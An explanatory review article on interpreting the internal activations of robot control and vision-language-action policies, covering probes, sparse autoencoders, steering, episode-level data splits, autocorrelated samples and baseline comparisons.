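# Representation analysis of reinforcement learning and robot control policies

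## What a control policy is and what its internal activity can tell us

A control policy is the function that maps what a robot or simulated agent observes to what it does next. In most current systems, it is a neural network. Designers choose the number and width of its layers, but training sets the weights, so nobody knows in advance what any particular number inside the network stands for. Representation analysis is the attempt to find out. Researchers record the internal numbers while the policy runs, decode quantities from them, compare them between networks, split them into parts, and edit them to see whether the robot moves differently.

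Early interpretability studies of reinforcement learning policies mostly treated the policy as a black box, perturbing observations to find which ones influenced a decision (*IMPACT-VLA*, 2026). Studies of internal activity have borrowed from two older fields. Neuroscience supplied methods for recurrent networks that control legs and arms, and language-model research supplied most of the methods for large policies that take camera images and a written instruction.

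*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a robot arm policy that was instructed to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket. The policy did this just as its training demonstrations had, but when the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, it put the soup on the floor. Several causes that differ inside the network would look the same on video. The network may never have located the basket, it may have located it and ignored the result, or it may have repeated a stored motion.

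### The control loop

At each time step, the policy receives an observation and returns an action. The action changes the world, which affects the next observation. In the can example, the observation includes one or more camera images, the instruction and, in many systems, proprioception, meaning the robot's measurements of its own joints and gripper. The action might be a small shift and rotation of the gripper plus a command to open or close it. A rollout is one run from start to success, failure or timeout.

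This arrangement is a closed loop, so small errors can compound. If the gripper stops a centimetre short of the can, the next image shows a situation that may not be in the training data, and the next action is then likely to be worse.

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Rush, Heckman and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot this way in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023). The reward depended on how closely the body's velocity matched the commanded velocity, minus penalties for knee collisions and abrupt changes in torque, among other things.

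Imitation learning needs no reward. People steer the robot through the task, and the network learns to reproduce their actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a policy that learned from 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) used more than 10,000 hours of robot data in *π0*. They point out that clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy learns little from them about how to recover from one. Developers also combine imitation learning with reinforcement learning. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), for instance, examines what reinforcement learning adds to OpenVLA.

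### From sensors to torques in a walking controller

Rush and colleagues' walking controller is small enough to follow completely. Its observation has 36 numbers: three body velocities, three rotation rates, three orientation angles, three commanded velocities, twelve joint angles and twelve joint speeds.

These numbers enter a dense layer. Such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and usually passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting vector is the layer's activation for that input. The controller has two such layers, which output 512 and 256 numbers.

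The next layer is a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which keeps information from one time step to the next. It holds two vectors of 128 numbers each, a cell state and a hidden state. Learned gates control how much of the old cell state is kept, how much new input is added, and how much passes to the hidden state. A final layer turns the hidden state into twelve motor torques, three per leg, and the loop starts again 20 milliseconds later.

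The memory matters because the 36 input signals leave out some information, such as the body's acceleration when it is shoved sideways. Rush and colleagues suggest that the recurrent state may encode this acceleration, though they add that the claim needs further decoding work. An analyst has only 256 recurrent values to search at each time step, and can treat them as the coordinates of a single point that moves through a 256-dimensional space as the robot walks.

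### From pixels to motion in a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a network that already handles images and text. OpenVLA is the clearest example, and it accepts the instruction about the can in ordinary English.

According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), two vision encoders each turn the camera image into 256 vectors, one per image patch. The model joins the two vectors for each patch, and a small network called a projector converts the result to the language model's input format. The instruction arrives as word pieces in the same format. Each patch or word piece occupies one token, which is a slot in the sequence that the model processes. Tokens can also hold robot actions.

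The sequence then passes through the backbone, the pretrained part of the model. OpenVLA's language model has 32 layers, and *ROCKET* (2026) gives their width as 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes an update for each token and adds it to that token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and researchers make most of their recordings and edits there.

Part of each update comes from attention, which moves information between positions. For each token, the layer scores how relevant other tokens are and adds an average of their information, weighted by those scores. The position that produces an action can therefore use information from the word "basket" and from the image patches that show a basket.

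Each OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers. For each number, the model divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 bins, and it represents each bin with one of 256 rarely used tokens in its vocabulary. If that range were −2 to +2 centimetres for sideways movement, each bin would cover about 0.16 millimetres. The model outputs seven of these tokens in a row, the robot moves, and the cycle repeats about six times a second.

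The image tokens alone produce 256 × 4,096 × 32 activations per camera frame, or about 33.6 million numbers, compared with 256 numbers in the walking controller's recurrent state. An analyst has to decide which activations to keep.

Other VLAs generate actions with a second network, called the action expert. Black and colleagues added an expert with 300 million parameters to a backbone with 3 billion. The expert reads from the backbone through attention and produces a short sequence of future actions together, called an action chunk. Their chunk has 50 actions, which is one second of motion at 50 actions per second.

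The π0 expert generates its chunk by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action in small steps. During training, the expert receives a blend of a demonstrated chunk A and random noise ε:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action). The expert learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, A − ε. At run time it starts from fresh noise and repeatedly takes a step of size δ along its predicted direction v:

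A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δv

Suppose one number in the chunk should be 0.8 and the noise happens to be −0.4. The direction is 1.2, and ten steps of 0.1 × 1.2 lead from −0.4 to 0.8. In a trained network the prediction changes along the way, so the real path bends. (Black and colleagues print the training target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own stepping rule.)

One person may reach around an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and the average of the two motions hits the obstacle. The noise lets flow matching produce either motion. *ACG* (2025) gives this ability to capture varied human demonstrations as a reason to use flow matching in imitation learning. Flow matching also complicates recording internal activity in π0, which runs its backbone once per chunk and its expert ten times.

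Nearly all of these models are fine-tuned, meaning that an already trained network is trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The weights start from their pretrained values, so the finished policy may keep some of what the network learned before and lose some. Designers can also shield part of a network from these changes. *π*0.6* (2025) explains that the π0.6 model blocks the training signal so that the action expert's errors don't alter the backbone.

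The policies below appear repeatedly in the literature. Most of the details come from Grant and colleagues, who compared five VLAs and used ACT, which takes no instruction, as a control.

| Policy | Parameters | Layers and width | How it produces actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 32 layers, 4,096 | Seven action tokens, one action at a time |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 32 layers, 4,096 | Direct prediction of 8 continuous actions |
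| π0.5 | 3 billion | Expert: 18 layers, 1,024 | Flow matching, 10 steps, 50 actions |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | Backbone: 32 layers, 960; expert: 32 layers, 480 | Flow matching, 10 steps, 50 actions |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 24 layers, 1,024 | Flow matching, in chunks |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | Action network: 16 layers | Flow matching, 4 steps, 16 actions |
| ACT | 80 million | Encoder and decoder | Decoding from a small latent code, 100 actions |

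Chunk length is a setting rather than a fixed property of a model. For example, *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) runs π0.5 with chunks of 32 actions.

### Four questions and the methods that answer them

A representation is the way a layer's activations are arranged across many inputs. Researchers often ask four questions about it, and they use a different method to answer each one.

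- Is a given quantity encoded? A probe, a small and usually linear model, tries to predict the quantity from the activations of the frozen network. For the can, the quantity could be the basket's position.
- Do two networks arrange the same inputs alike? Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. It could compare the policy before and after fine-tuning on the can task.
- What features are there, if nobody names them in advance? A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One of them might turn out to be active whenever the gripper closes.
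- Does the policy use what the other methods find? An intervention changes the activations during a run, and the analyst watches what the robot does. If the aim is to push behaviour towards a chosen outcome, the intervention is called steering.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference between reading a feature and using it. A feature is observable at a layer if one fixed function recovers its value from that layer's activations for every input. It is controllable if one fixed edit rule at that layer brings the resulting behaviour into a chosen range for every input. In practice, both properties hold only to a degree, and neither guarantees the other.

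A policy's activations can contain information about an instruction that the policy hardly needs. Grant and colleagues trained probes that identified, with over 99% accuracy, what kind of prompt a VLA had received. Yet on LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated pick-and-place tasks, OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction, succeeding in 96% of runs with an empty prompt and 100% with the correct one. On LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene allows several goals, an empty prompt cut success from 98% to 12%. Whether a policy uses the instruction can therefore change with the task, even when the network stays the same.

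Interventions work on small controllers too. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* combines physical pushes with the removal of individual neurons to find which ones a walking robot needs to recover its balance.

### What changes when the network drives a robot

Most of these methods grew up on language models, and four differences affect how well they carry over.

A control policy outputs motion. In a language model, an analyst can project an intermediate activation onto the vocabulary and read off words, a technique called the logit lens. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that this does not transfer to vision-language-action (VLA) models, because their actions belong to a control space and not to a language. Even for OpenVLA, the projection could give at most a bin number along one axis. To name a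 feature, an analyst therefore has to match its activity against video or robot measurements, which takes longer and leaves more room for wrong guesses.

A policy's input sequence may hold image patches, words and joint angles, and a method that treats all tokens alike can lose the differences between them. How much this matters depends on whether the goal is to read the activations or to change them. Buurmeijer and colleagues averaged activations over all token positions and could still decode the arm's position well. But when Grant and colleagues averaged activations over the action tokens of π0.5 and wrote the SAE's reconstruction back into the network, the policy's success rate fell to nearly zero.

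Successive samples are nearly identical because the can and the camera's view of it hardly change between two control steps. Grant and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.86 between SAE codes at neighbouring time steps, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. A rollout of 300 steps therefore contains far fewer than 300 independent observations, and any statistic calculated as if all 300 were independent will look too certain.

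The effect of editing a policy's activations can be judged only by running the robot. Jin and colleagues replaced the activations at one middle layer of OpenVLA with SAE reconstructions that preserved 99.9% of their variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. They attribute the drop to small errors that moved the output into neighbouring action bins and built up over time. Failed runs typically ended with the arm almost still, so the image stopped changing and nothing prompted the policy to move again. With the same kind of replacement, π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95% of runs at every layer they tried.

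Such tests take a lot of computation. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts and used roughly 10,000 GPU-hours. Success rates also don't show changes in how the robot does the task. When Jin and colleagues amplified one feature in the π0.5 action expert, the robot lifted a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher on average and still completed all 20 trials.

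## Recording activations and dividing the data

To test whether a policy has located the basket, an analyst needs many recorded activations, each with a label such as the basket's position. Saving every activation is rarely practical. In OpenVLA, the activations for the image tokens alone take up about 67 megabytes per camera frame at two bytes per number, so 50 episodes (rollouts) of 300 steps each would fill about a terabyte. Averaging over the 256 image tokens at each layer cuts that to 4 gigabytes but discards information, as does every other way of saving less.

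### Layers and hooks

The choice of which layer to record can change the results. Grant and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a task's goal from activations in π0.5's backbone. Accuracy was 56.4% at layer 0, 76.4% at layer 13 and 68.9% at layer 17, so recording only the last layer would have understated what the backbone encodes.

Buurmeijer and colleagues trained a probe at each layer and reported the highest held-out score. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overestimate how well the probe performs. Choosing the layer on one set of episodes and scoring it on another removes this bias.

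Analysts usually record activations with a hook, a small function that copies or changes a layer's output as the network runs. SmolVLA's code doesn't call the function where hooks are normally attached, so Grant and colleagues hooked the feed-forward block inside each layer. That block supplies only part of the layer's update, and in early layers its output did not encode the instruction. The robot completed 0 of 50 episodes when they copied only this output from runs with the true instruction into runs with filler words, and 44 of 50 when they copied the full residual stream.

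A hook can also be attached to something the policy never uses. Writing the activations back unchanged doesn't detect this, because the action stays the same whether or not the hook is connected. The analyst should also write in different activations and check that the action changes. When Grant and colleagues inserted activations from another task into ACT, the actions were exactly the same, so they could learn nothing about cross-task effects at that site.

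### Averaging over tokens

Buurmeijer and colleagues averaged all backbone tokens into one vector per layer and left out the action expert. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) averaged only the instruction's tokens. Grant and colleagues kept π0.5's 50 action tokens separate by default.

Averaging over tokens can dilute a signal. With 256 image tokens and 12 instruction tokens, the whole instruction gets 4.5% of the weight and a single changed word gets 0.4%. Attention spreads some of the word's information to other positions, so the loss may be smaller than these weights imply. If a probe on the average fails, the information may be missing or just diluted. Even a successful probe doesn't show which tokens carried the information.

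Buurmeijer and colleagues could still decode the arm's position after averaging. Their probes reached an R² of 0.81 to 1.00, where R² is the share of a quantity's variance that the prediction accounts for.

### Denoising steps

"The activation at layer 12" is ambiguous in a flow-matching model such as π0.5, whose action expert produces a different activation at that layer in each of its ten denoising steps. By the last step, the action the expert receives as input is nearly finished, so a probe that predicts the next movement might only be recovering that input.

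Jiang and colleagues recorded activations from every layer at every step, applied each model's output layer to them, and compared the results under the original instruction and a changed one. The difference was generally larger at later steps, so recording only the first step would have made the instruction look less influential. However, the results come from a single successful rollout per model and give little evidence of how much the pattern varies between episodes.

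The random noise also matters. Jiang and colleagues used the same starting noise for both instructions, so the noise could not cause the difference. Grant and colleagues reused the noise in their physical replays but not in simulation. Saving the noise with each recording takes almost no effort.

### The policy's own rollouts or demonstrations

Stored demonstrations let an analyst give several policies the same inputs. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested three of their four VLAs on the same two datasets, but used a different one for OpenVLA. Because a person controlled the robot during the demonstrations, the recordings may contain few of the situations that the policy's own actions would lead to. The action labels also record what the person did, which may differ from what the policy would have done.

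For their steering experiments, the same researchers fitted probes to 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy. Such data include the policy's own mistakes. Unlike text data, they also come from a closed loop, in which a representation helps cause the physical changes that an analyst may want to decode from it, as Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. A probe might predict the can's future height only because the policy is about to lift it. Two policies running freely will also see different images, so to compare them, an analyst can save the observations from one policy's rollouts and feed them to both.

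The choice of rollouts also matters. Grant and colleagues trained the SAEs in one comparison on successful rollouts only, and SAEs trained this way may describe failures badly. In one large test of π0.5 and SmolVLA, the simulation software started all 50 episodes of a task from the same initial state, so the extra episodes added no new layouts. Layout can determine whether a policy succeeds. On one LIBERO-10 task, π0.5 failed in all 25 episodes from one range of random seeds but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges.

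Small simulated controllers make it easier to record many kinds of data. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated rat on four tasks and recorded 25 trials per task for each network design. They logged joint angles, forces and sensory inputs along with the activity of the recurrent layers. To compare activity with behaviour, they grouped the behaviour into 50 clusters and averaged the activity within each. The clusters give a manageable set of behaviours, but averaging hides the order of events within each one.

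### How many independent observations there are

Fifty episodes of 300 steps give 15,000 rows. If the correlation between one step and the next is r, and it fades geometrically at longer gaps (r², r³ and so on), the mean of n rows is about as precise as the mean of this many independent rows:

n_eff = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

With r = 0.95, the effective sample size is 15,000 × 0.05/1.95, or about 385. A standard error calculated as if all 15,000 rows were independent would be about six times too small. The formula needs an ordinary correlation, calculated after subtracting the mean, so the cosine similarity of 0.86 between neighbouring SAE codes can't be used for r.

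The number of independent values in a recording differs between layers of the same network. Merel and colleagues found that units in the rat's core layer typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds, while units in the policy layers varied within a second. If one unit's autocorrelation decays with a time constant of 5 seconds and another's with 0.5 seconds, a one-minute trial gives roughly 6 independent values for the first and 60 for the second.

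Labels can reduce the number further. A label that stays the same throughout an episode, such as success or the basket's starting position, has only 50 independent values in this dataset. A label that depends only on the task has ten if there are ten tasks. Splitting each time step into tokens doesn't add independent samples. Grant and colleagues trained each SAE on 500,000 activations, but these came from about 10,000 passes through the network. In one of their intervention tests, they noted that the 35 episodes at each setting formed only seven groups, because episodes in a group shared a source recording.

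### Dividing the data into training and test sets

If an analyst shuffles all 15,000 rows and holds out 10%, about 99% of the test rows will have a neighbouring time step in the training set (1 − 0.1²). A flexible enough probe can then score well by memorising the neighbours, because adjacent steps are similar. In Grant and colleagues' SAE codes, 61% to 71% of the features active in either of two adjacent steps were active in both, compared with 12% to 18% for random pairs. If the label is constant within an episode, the probe only has to identify the episode.

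Keeping whole episodes together prevents this. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) splits its data by episode for this reason. For one dataset of 127,500 frames, it uses 68 episodes for training and 17 for testing, and it centres the data using means from the training episodes alone. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) splits most of its datasets similarly and tunes the probe's regularisation on held-out training episodes. *LARY* (2026), a benchmark for representations of actions in video, uses random stratified splits for classification. Stratifying keeps the mix of classes equal in both parts, but it does not by itself keep clips from the same recording together.

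The main VLA probing studies give less detail about their splits.

| Study | What the probe reads | How the test data were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Average of all backbone tokens | "Held-out 10% split", unit not specified |
| Grant and colleagues, goal classifier | π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | Five-fold cross-validation on 114 samples, grouping not specified |
| Jiang and colleagues | Average of instruction tokens | Held-out samples, selection not specified |

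This affects how far to trust one of Buurmeijer and colleagues' main results, that probes recover the robot's state better than its actions. An arm's position usually changes more slowly than its commands, so if the 10% split was by time step, leakage could have raised the state scores more than the action scores. The researchers offer other explanations for the low action scores, including noisier action data from real robots. A split by episode would show how much of the gap remains without this leakage.

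Splitting by episode shows only whether a probe works on new runs of familiar tasks. Testing it on new table layouts requires holding out whole scenes, and testing it on new tasks requires holding out whole tasks. Jiang and colleagues' simulated dataset pairs each of ten scenes with six possible target objects, for 60 combinations, and each of the ten objects is the target in six scenes. An analyst can therefore train a target probe on nine scenes and test it on the tenth, because every object is still the target in at least five training scenes. A probe that identifies the scene should be tested on held-out targets instead, since holding out a scene would leave no training examples of it.

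### Confounds in robot data

Even a careful split of the data can't separate two things that always occur together. If a can of soup always stands at the left edge of the table, probes for "soup can" and "left edge" have identical labels, and more episodes from the same scene won't help. Grant and colleagues raise the same problem for steering, because an object and its usual location vary together in every learned feature.

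One remedy is to move the object. On a real arm, Grant and colleagues recorded the action expert's activations during one task, moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and wrote the recorded activations back into the policy during new runs. The arm went to the old location in all 50 runs. Without the edit, it went to the new one, so the recorded activations encoded the old location rather than tracking the object. In simulation, they could not tell whether the location was relative to the workspace or to the rest of the scene. Shifting the entire simulated world would distinguish these possibilities, but they did not try it.

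Another remedy is to change only the instruction. Jiang and colleagues kept each scene and the robot's starting position fixed while naming each of six objects in turn, so the scene no longer revealed the target. However, a shorter instruction shifts the position of later tokens. Grant and colleagues avoided this in their goal-steering tests by replacing the instruction with filler words that took up the same number of tokens.

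Task identity can be a harder confound to notice. Grant and colleagues predicted episode length from OpenVLA-OFT's activations with an average R² of 0.87, but probes also identified the task with 97.7% to 100% accuracy, and some tasks take longer than others. A probe could therefore score well by identifying the task and returning its usual length, even if the policy doesn't represent how long the episode will take. To rule this out, an analyst could predict only the differences in length between episodes of the same task.

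### Null tests for slow signals

Every pick-and-place episode starts with an empty gripper and ends with the object in a new place. Any unit whose activity drifts steadily during the episode will therefore correlate with "the object has been lifted", whether or not it responds to the object.

Unrelated signals can correlate by chance as well. If two signals each have a step-to-step correlation of r, the effective number of observations for the correlation between them is about n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²), where n is the number of steps. With r = 0.95, an episode of 300 steps gives about 15 effective observations. Chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.26 in that case, compared with 0.06 for 300 independent steps. In a layer of 4,096 units with r = 0.95, roughly 200 would have a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude with an unrelated label that has the same r, in a single episode.

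Neuroscientists have had this problem with real recordings. *Striatal Action-Value Neurons Reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) applied a standard test for neurons that encode the value of a choice to unrelated recordings, including some from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. The test still found many "value" neurons, because it treated successive trials as independent.

Pairing each intact label series with the activations from a different episode is a better test than shuffling individual rows, which destroys the slow drift that produces the false result. After trimming or aligning episodes of different lengths, the analyst refits the probe on many mismatched pairings and compares their scores with the real one. The mismatched scores will often be well above zero because all episodes follow a similar course from start to finish, so only the amount by which the real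 score exceeds them is specific to the episode. If the claim is about more than recognising the task, the swaps should stay within a task.

Shifting the labels in time is an alternative when there are few episodes. In *Nonsense Correlations in Neuroscience* (2020), Kenneth Harris compared several tests on simulated drifting signals and found that shifting worked only if one of the signals was stationary, meaning that its statistics stayed the same throughout. Shifting therefore suits a robot that walks steadily better than one that picks up a can. Circular shifts, which move the end of a series to its beginning, could give many false positives. In a pick-and-place episode, a circular shift would put the finished scene before the first reach. In a steady walk, a shift of exactly one stride lines the signals up again, so the test needs shifts of many different lengths.

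The number of episodes also limits how strong the evidence can be. With five successes and five failures, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. Even if the real assignment gives the best score, the p-value can't be lower than 1/252, or about 0.004, however many time steps each episode contains. If an analyst tests 18 layers separately and applies a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, the lowest possible corrected p-value is about 0.07.

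## Training a probe and judging its score

Once the recordings are split by episode, an analyst can fit a probe in a few lines of code. Judging its score takes more care, because a probe can score well on a layer that only passes along the policy's inputs, and many of the quantities researchers decode from robot policies are inputs.

### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of a layer's activations:

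ŷ = w·x + b

Here x is the activation vector, w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is an offset. If the label y is continuous, such as the basket's position in centimetres, the usual method is ridge regression, which finds the w and b that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training rows, and the second term penalises large weights. The matrix X holds the training activations as rows. If the analyst first subtracts the training means from X and y, the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix.

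The penalty matters because policies have wide layers. A probe on one OpenVLA layer has 4,096 weights, while 50 episodes give only 50 independent values of the basket's starting position. Without a penalty, the probe can fit those values through accidental patterns. Analysts usually try values of λ across several powers of ten and keep the one that predicts best on training episodes set aside for this comparison. Before fitting, they also tend to rescale all units to the same variance, because a unit with tiny fluctuations needs a large weight and would otherwise incur a larger penalty.

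For a yes-or-no label, such as whether the gripper holds the can, logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], plus the same penalty on the weights. Confident mistakes add the most to the cross-entropy. If the gripper is empty, a prediction of 0.99 that it holds the can adds 4.6, and a prediction of 0.6 adds 0.9. With more than two categories, the probe has a weight vector for each and picks the category with the highest score.

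Some properties have an order but no natural unit. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, trained a logistic probe to predict which of two objects was heavier, more fragile or more expensive from the difference between the model's activations for each.

Researchers normally fit a separate probe for each quantity at each layer and plot the scores against depth. Xu chose the best layer by cross-validation on the training objects and then scored it on different objects.

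### What R² and accuracy measure

On held-out rows, the score for a continuous quantity is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean label. A perfect probe scores 1 and a constant guess of the mean scores 0. A probe that does worse than the constant guess has a negative score, with no lower limit.

R² depends on how much the quantity varies. If the basket's position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of 10 × √0.05, or about 2.2 centimetres. If the standard deviation is 2 centimetres, the same R² means an error of about 0.4 centimetres. Spreading the baskets over a wider table can therefore raise R² without making the probe any more precise, so it helps to report the error in centimetres too.

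Accuracy has a similar weakness. If the gripper is open in 90% of frames, a probe that always predicts "open" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which Xu used, averages the accuracy within each class, so the same probe scores 50%.

### Nonlinear probes and control tasks

A linear probe can fail even when a layer contains the information. Suppose the positions of the gripper and the can are weighted sums of the layer's activations. The distance between them involves squares and a square root, so a linear probe may predict it badly. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with at least one hidden layer, could predict it better, but the MLP may be calculating the distance itself from the two positions. Its success would then be only weak evidence that the policy represents distance.

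Sometimes changing the label removes the need for a flexible probe. For example, angles of 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers, so a linear probe can predict the sine and cosine instead. A flexible probe is more justified for a depth map, which gives the distance to every visible point. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) decodes depth with a transformer-based probe of the same capacity at every layer, so differences between layers can't come from a larger probe.

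A nonlinear probe is also harder to interpret, because the direction in activation space that raises its output can change from one input to the next. A linear probe's weights define one direction for all inputs, and Buurmeijer and colleagues used such directions to steer a robot.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because these labels don't follow grammar, a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

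| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored a tenth of a percentage point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it could memorise far more. The linear probe could also memorise a good deal, so a score isn't trustworthy just because the probe is linear.

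Robot data have no words to give random labels to, so the analyst has to label something else that occurs in both the training and the test data. If an analyst gives each episode its own random label and holds out whole episodes for testing, the control score will be at chance however flexible the probe is, because the probe has memorised labels only for episodes that are not in the test data. Giving random labels to tasks, scenes or stages of an episode avoids this problem.

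*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a language-model study, uses two controls suited to ordered data. One gives every state at the same position in the sequence the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In a pick-and-place task, the random-label control would measure how well a probe can score by recognising the stage of the episode. Comparing the real score with the score on shuffled labels would show whether the probe can distinguish between episodes at the same stage.

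For continuous quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) permutes the labels ten times to get a control error, then calculates the probe error reduction, 1 − (probe error/control error). If a probe's estimate of the basket's position is off by 2 centimetres on average and the control's is off by 8, the reduction is 0.75. With robot data, the permutation should swap the labels of whole episodes.

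*Probing via Prompting* (2022) rightly objects that a probe's success on a control task's random labels can come from helpful information in the representation, not only from the probe's capacity. A layer that clearly identifies each word makes any word-based labelling easier to learn. Consistent with this, Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), which they think may be because word identity is easier to read from the first. Likewise, a policy that clearly represents its current task will make task-based random labels easy to learn. Selectivity is therefore more useful for choosing between probes on one layer than for ranking layers.

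### Raw inputs and untrained networks

A control task tests the probe itself. Other baselines test whether the policy's training affected the score. For one of these, the analyst trains the same kind of probe on the raw observation. If this probe scores just as well, the original score is no evidence that the policy computed the quantity.

A baseline probe trained on raw observations needs as much tuning as the main probe. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), probes trained on 50 episodes predicted how much of a task π0.5 had completed, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 100 episodes from outside the training distribution. The mean R² was 0.807 for the probe on π0.5's embeddings and −2,627.7 for the probe on raw observations. The paper concludes that progress can't be recovered linearly from the raw observations. But the raw probe's average error was 11.97, while always guessing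 0.5 would give an average error of about 0.25 if progress rises steadily. The raw probe extrapolated badly, and a stronger penalty or a limit on its predictions might have produced a much better baseline.

The second baseline is a probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Such a probe can score surprisingly well because random layers mix their inputs without necessarily destroying the information in them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which studies language models, uses the network at initialization as this baseline. It also fits a probe to a random matrix the same size as the activations, to see how well the probe can score when its input contains no information.

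Comparing a VLA with the pretrained vision-language model it was built from also helps separate the effect of robot training from that of earlier training. *From Recovery to Drop-off* applies the same depth probe to a VLA and its parent model. The VLA scored lower at all 36 layers, and over the last eight its score fell by 0.123 while the parent's rose by 0.040.

### When the answer is already in the input

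These baselines matter more for robots than for language models, because a robot's sensors measure many of the quantities that researchers want to decode. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), a study of camera failures, π0.5 receives three coordinates for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and two for its finger joints. The researchers convert these eight numbers to discrete values and put them in the language model's input. The values can stay readable in the residual stream for many layers even if the policy doesn't use them, so a probe that recovers the gripper's position from this model may show only that no layer erased it.

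One solution is to withhold the measurements during recording. Xu gave several VLAs a vector of zeros in place of the robot's state and left the state text out of π0.5's prompt. This stops the probe from copying the input, but the policy may behave oddly when a signal it normally receives is missing. Training a second policy without the signal avoids that problem, but it means studying a different network. *Blackout vs. Freeze* trains π0.5 and GR00T with and without the signal, though with only one random seed each.

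In an invented example, a policy receives a camera image and a robot arm's seven joint angles, and an analyst wants to know whether a middle layer represents the gripper's height. The height has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres.

| What the probe reads | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the trained policy | 0.95 | 2.2 cm |
| Raw joint angles | 0.93 | 2.6 cm |
| Same layer with random weights | 0.90 | 3.2 cm |

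Although 0.95 is a high score, it supports only a modest claim about how well the policy has learned to represent height. It is 0.05 higher than the score for a random network and 0.02 higher than the score for the raw input. Both baselines score well because the joint angles determine the height through the arm's geometry. A weighted sum of the angles already approximates the height well, and a random network preserves most of this information.

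The analyst can check whether the gain of 0.02 is more than noise by resampling whole test episodes many times and recalculating the difference each time. If the resulting interval runs from −0.01 to 0.05, the layer may be no better than the raw input. If the gain holds up, the analyst can then add squares and products of the joint angles to the raw-input baseline. If that raises the baseline to 0.99, the layer's advantage could come from nonlinear functions that approximate the arm's geometry.

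The joint angles do not give the position of the basket. Suppose probes for that position scored 0.95 on the trained layer, 0.30 on the pixels and joint angles, and 0.40 on the random network. The analyst could then say that training had made the position much easier to read.

### Maps in the memory of blind navigation agents

An earlier reinforcement learning study shows that a probe gives stronger evidence when the quantity it predicts is missing from the input. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents had no camera or touch sensor, and their only inputs were the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. They still reached the goal in 95% of runs in houses they had never visited, mostly by following walls.

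An agent that follows walls without a touch sensor has to work out when it has hit something. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe on such an agent's LSTM memory, and it identified collisions with 98% accuracy. They compare this with 50% for random guessing, which is the right baseline only if collisions make up about half of the test data. They then retrained the probe with a penalty that favours using few neurons. The ten neurons with the largest weights, out of 3,072, were enough for 96% accuracy.

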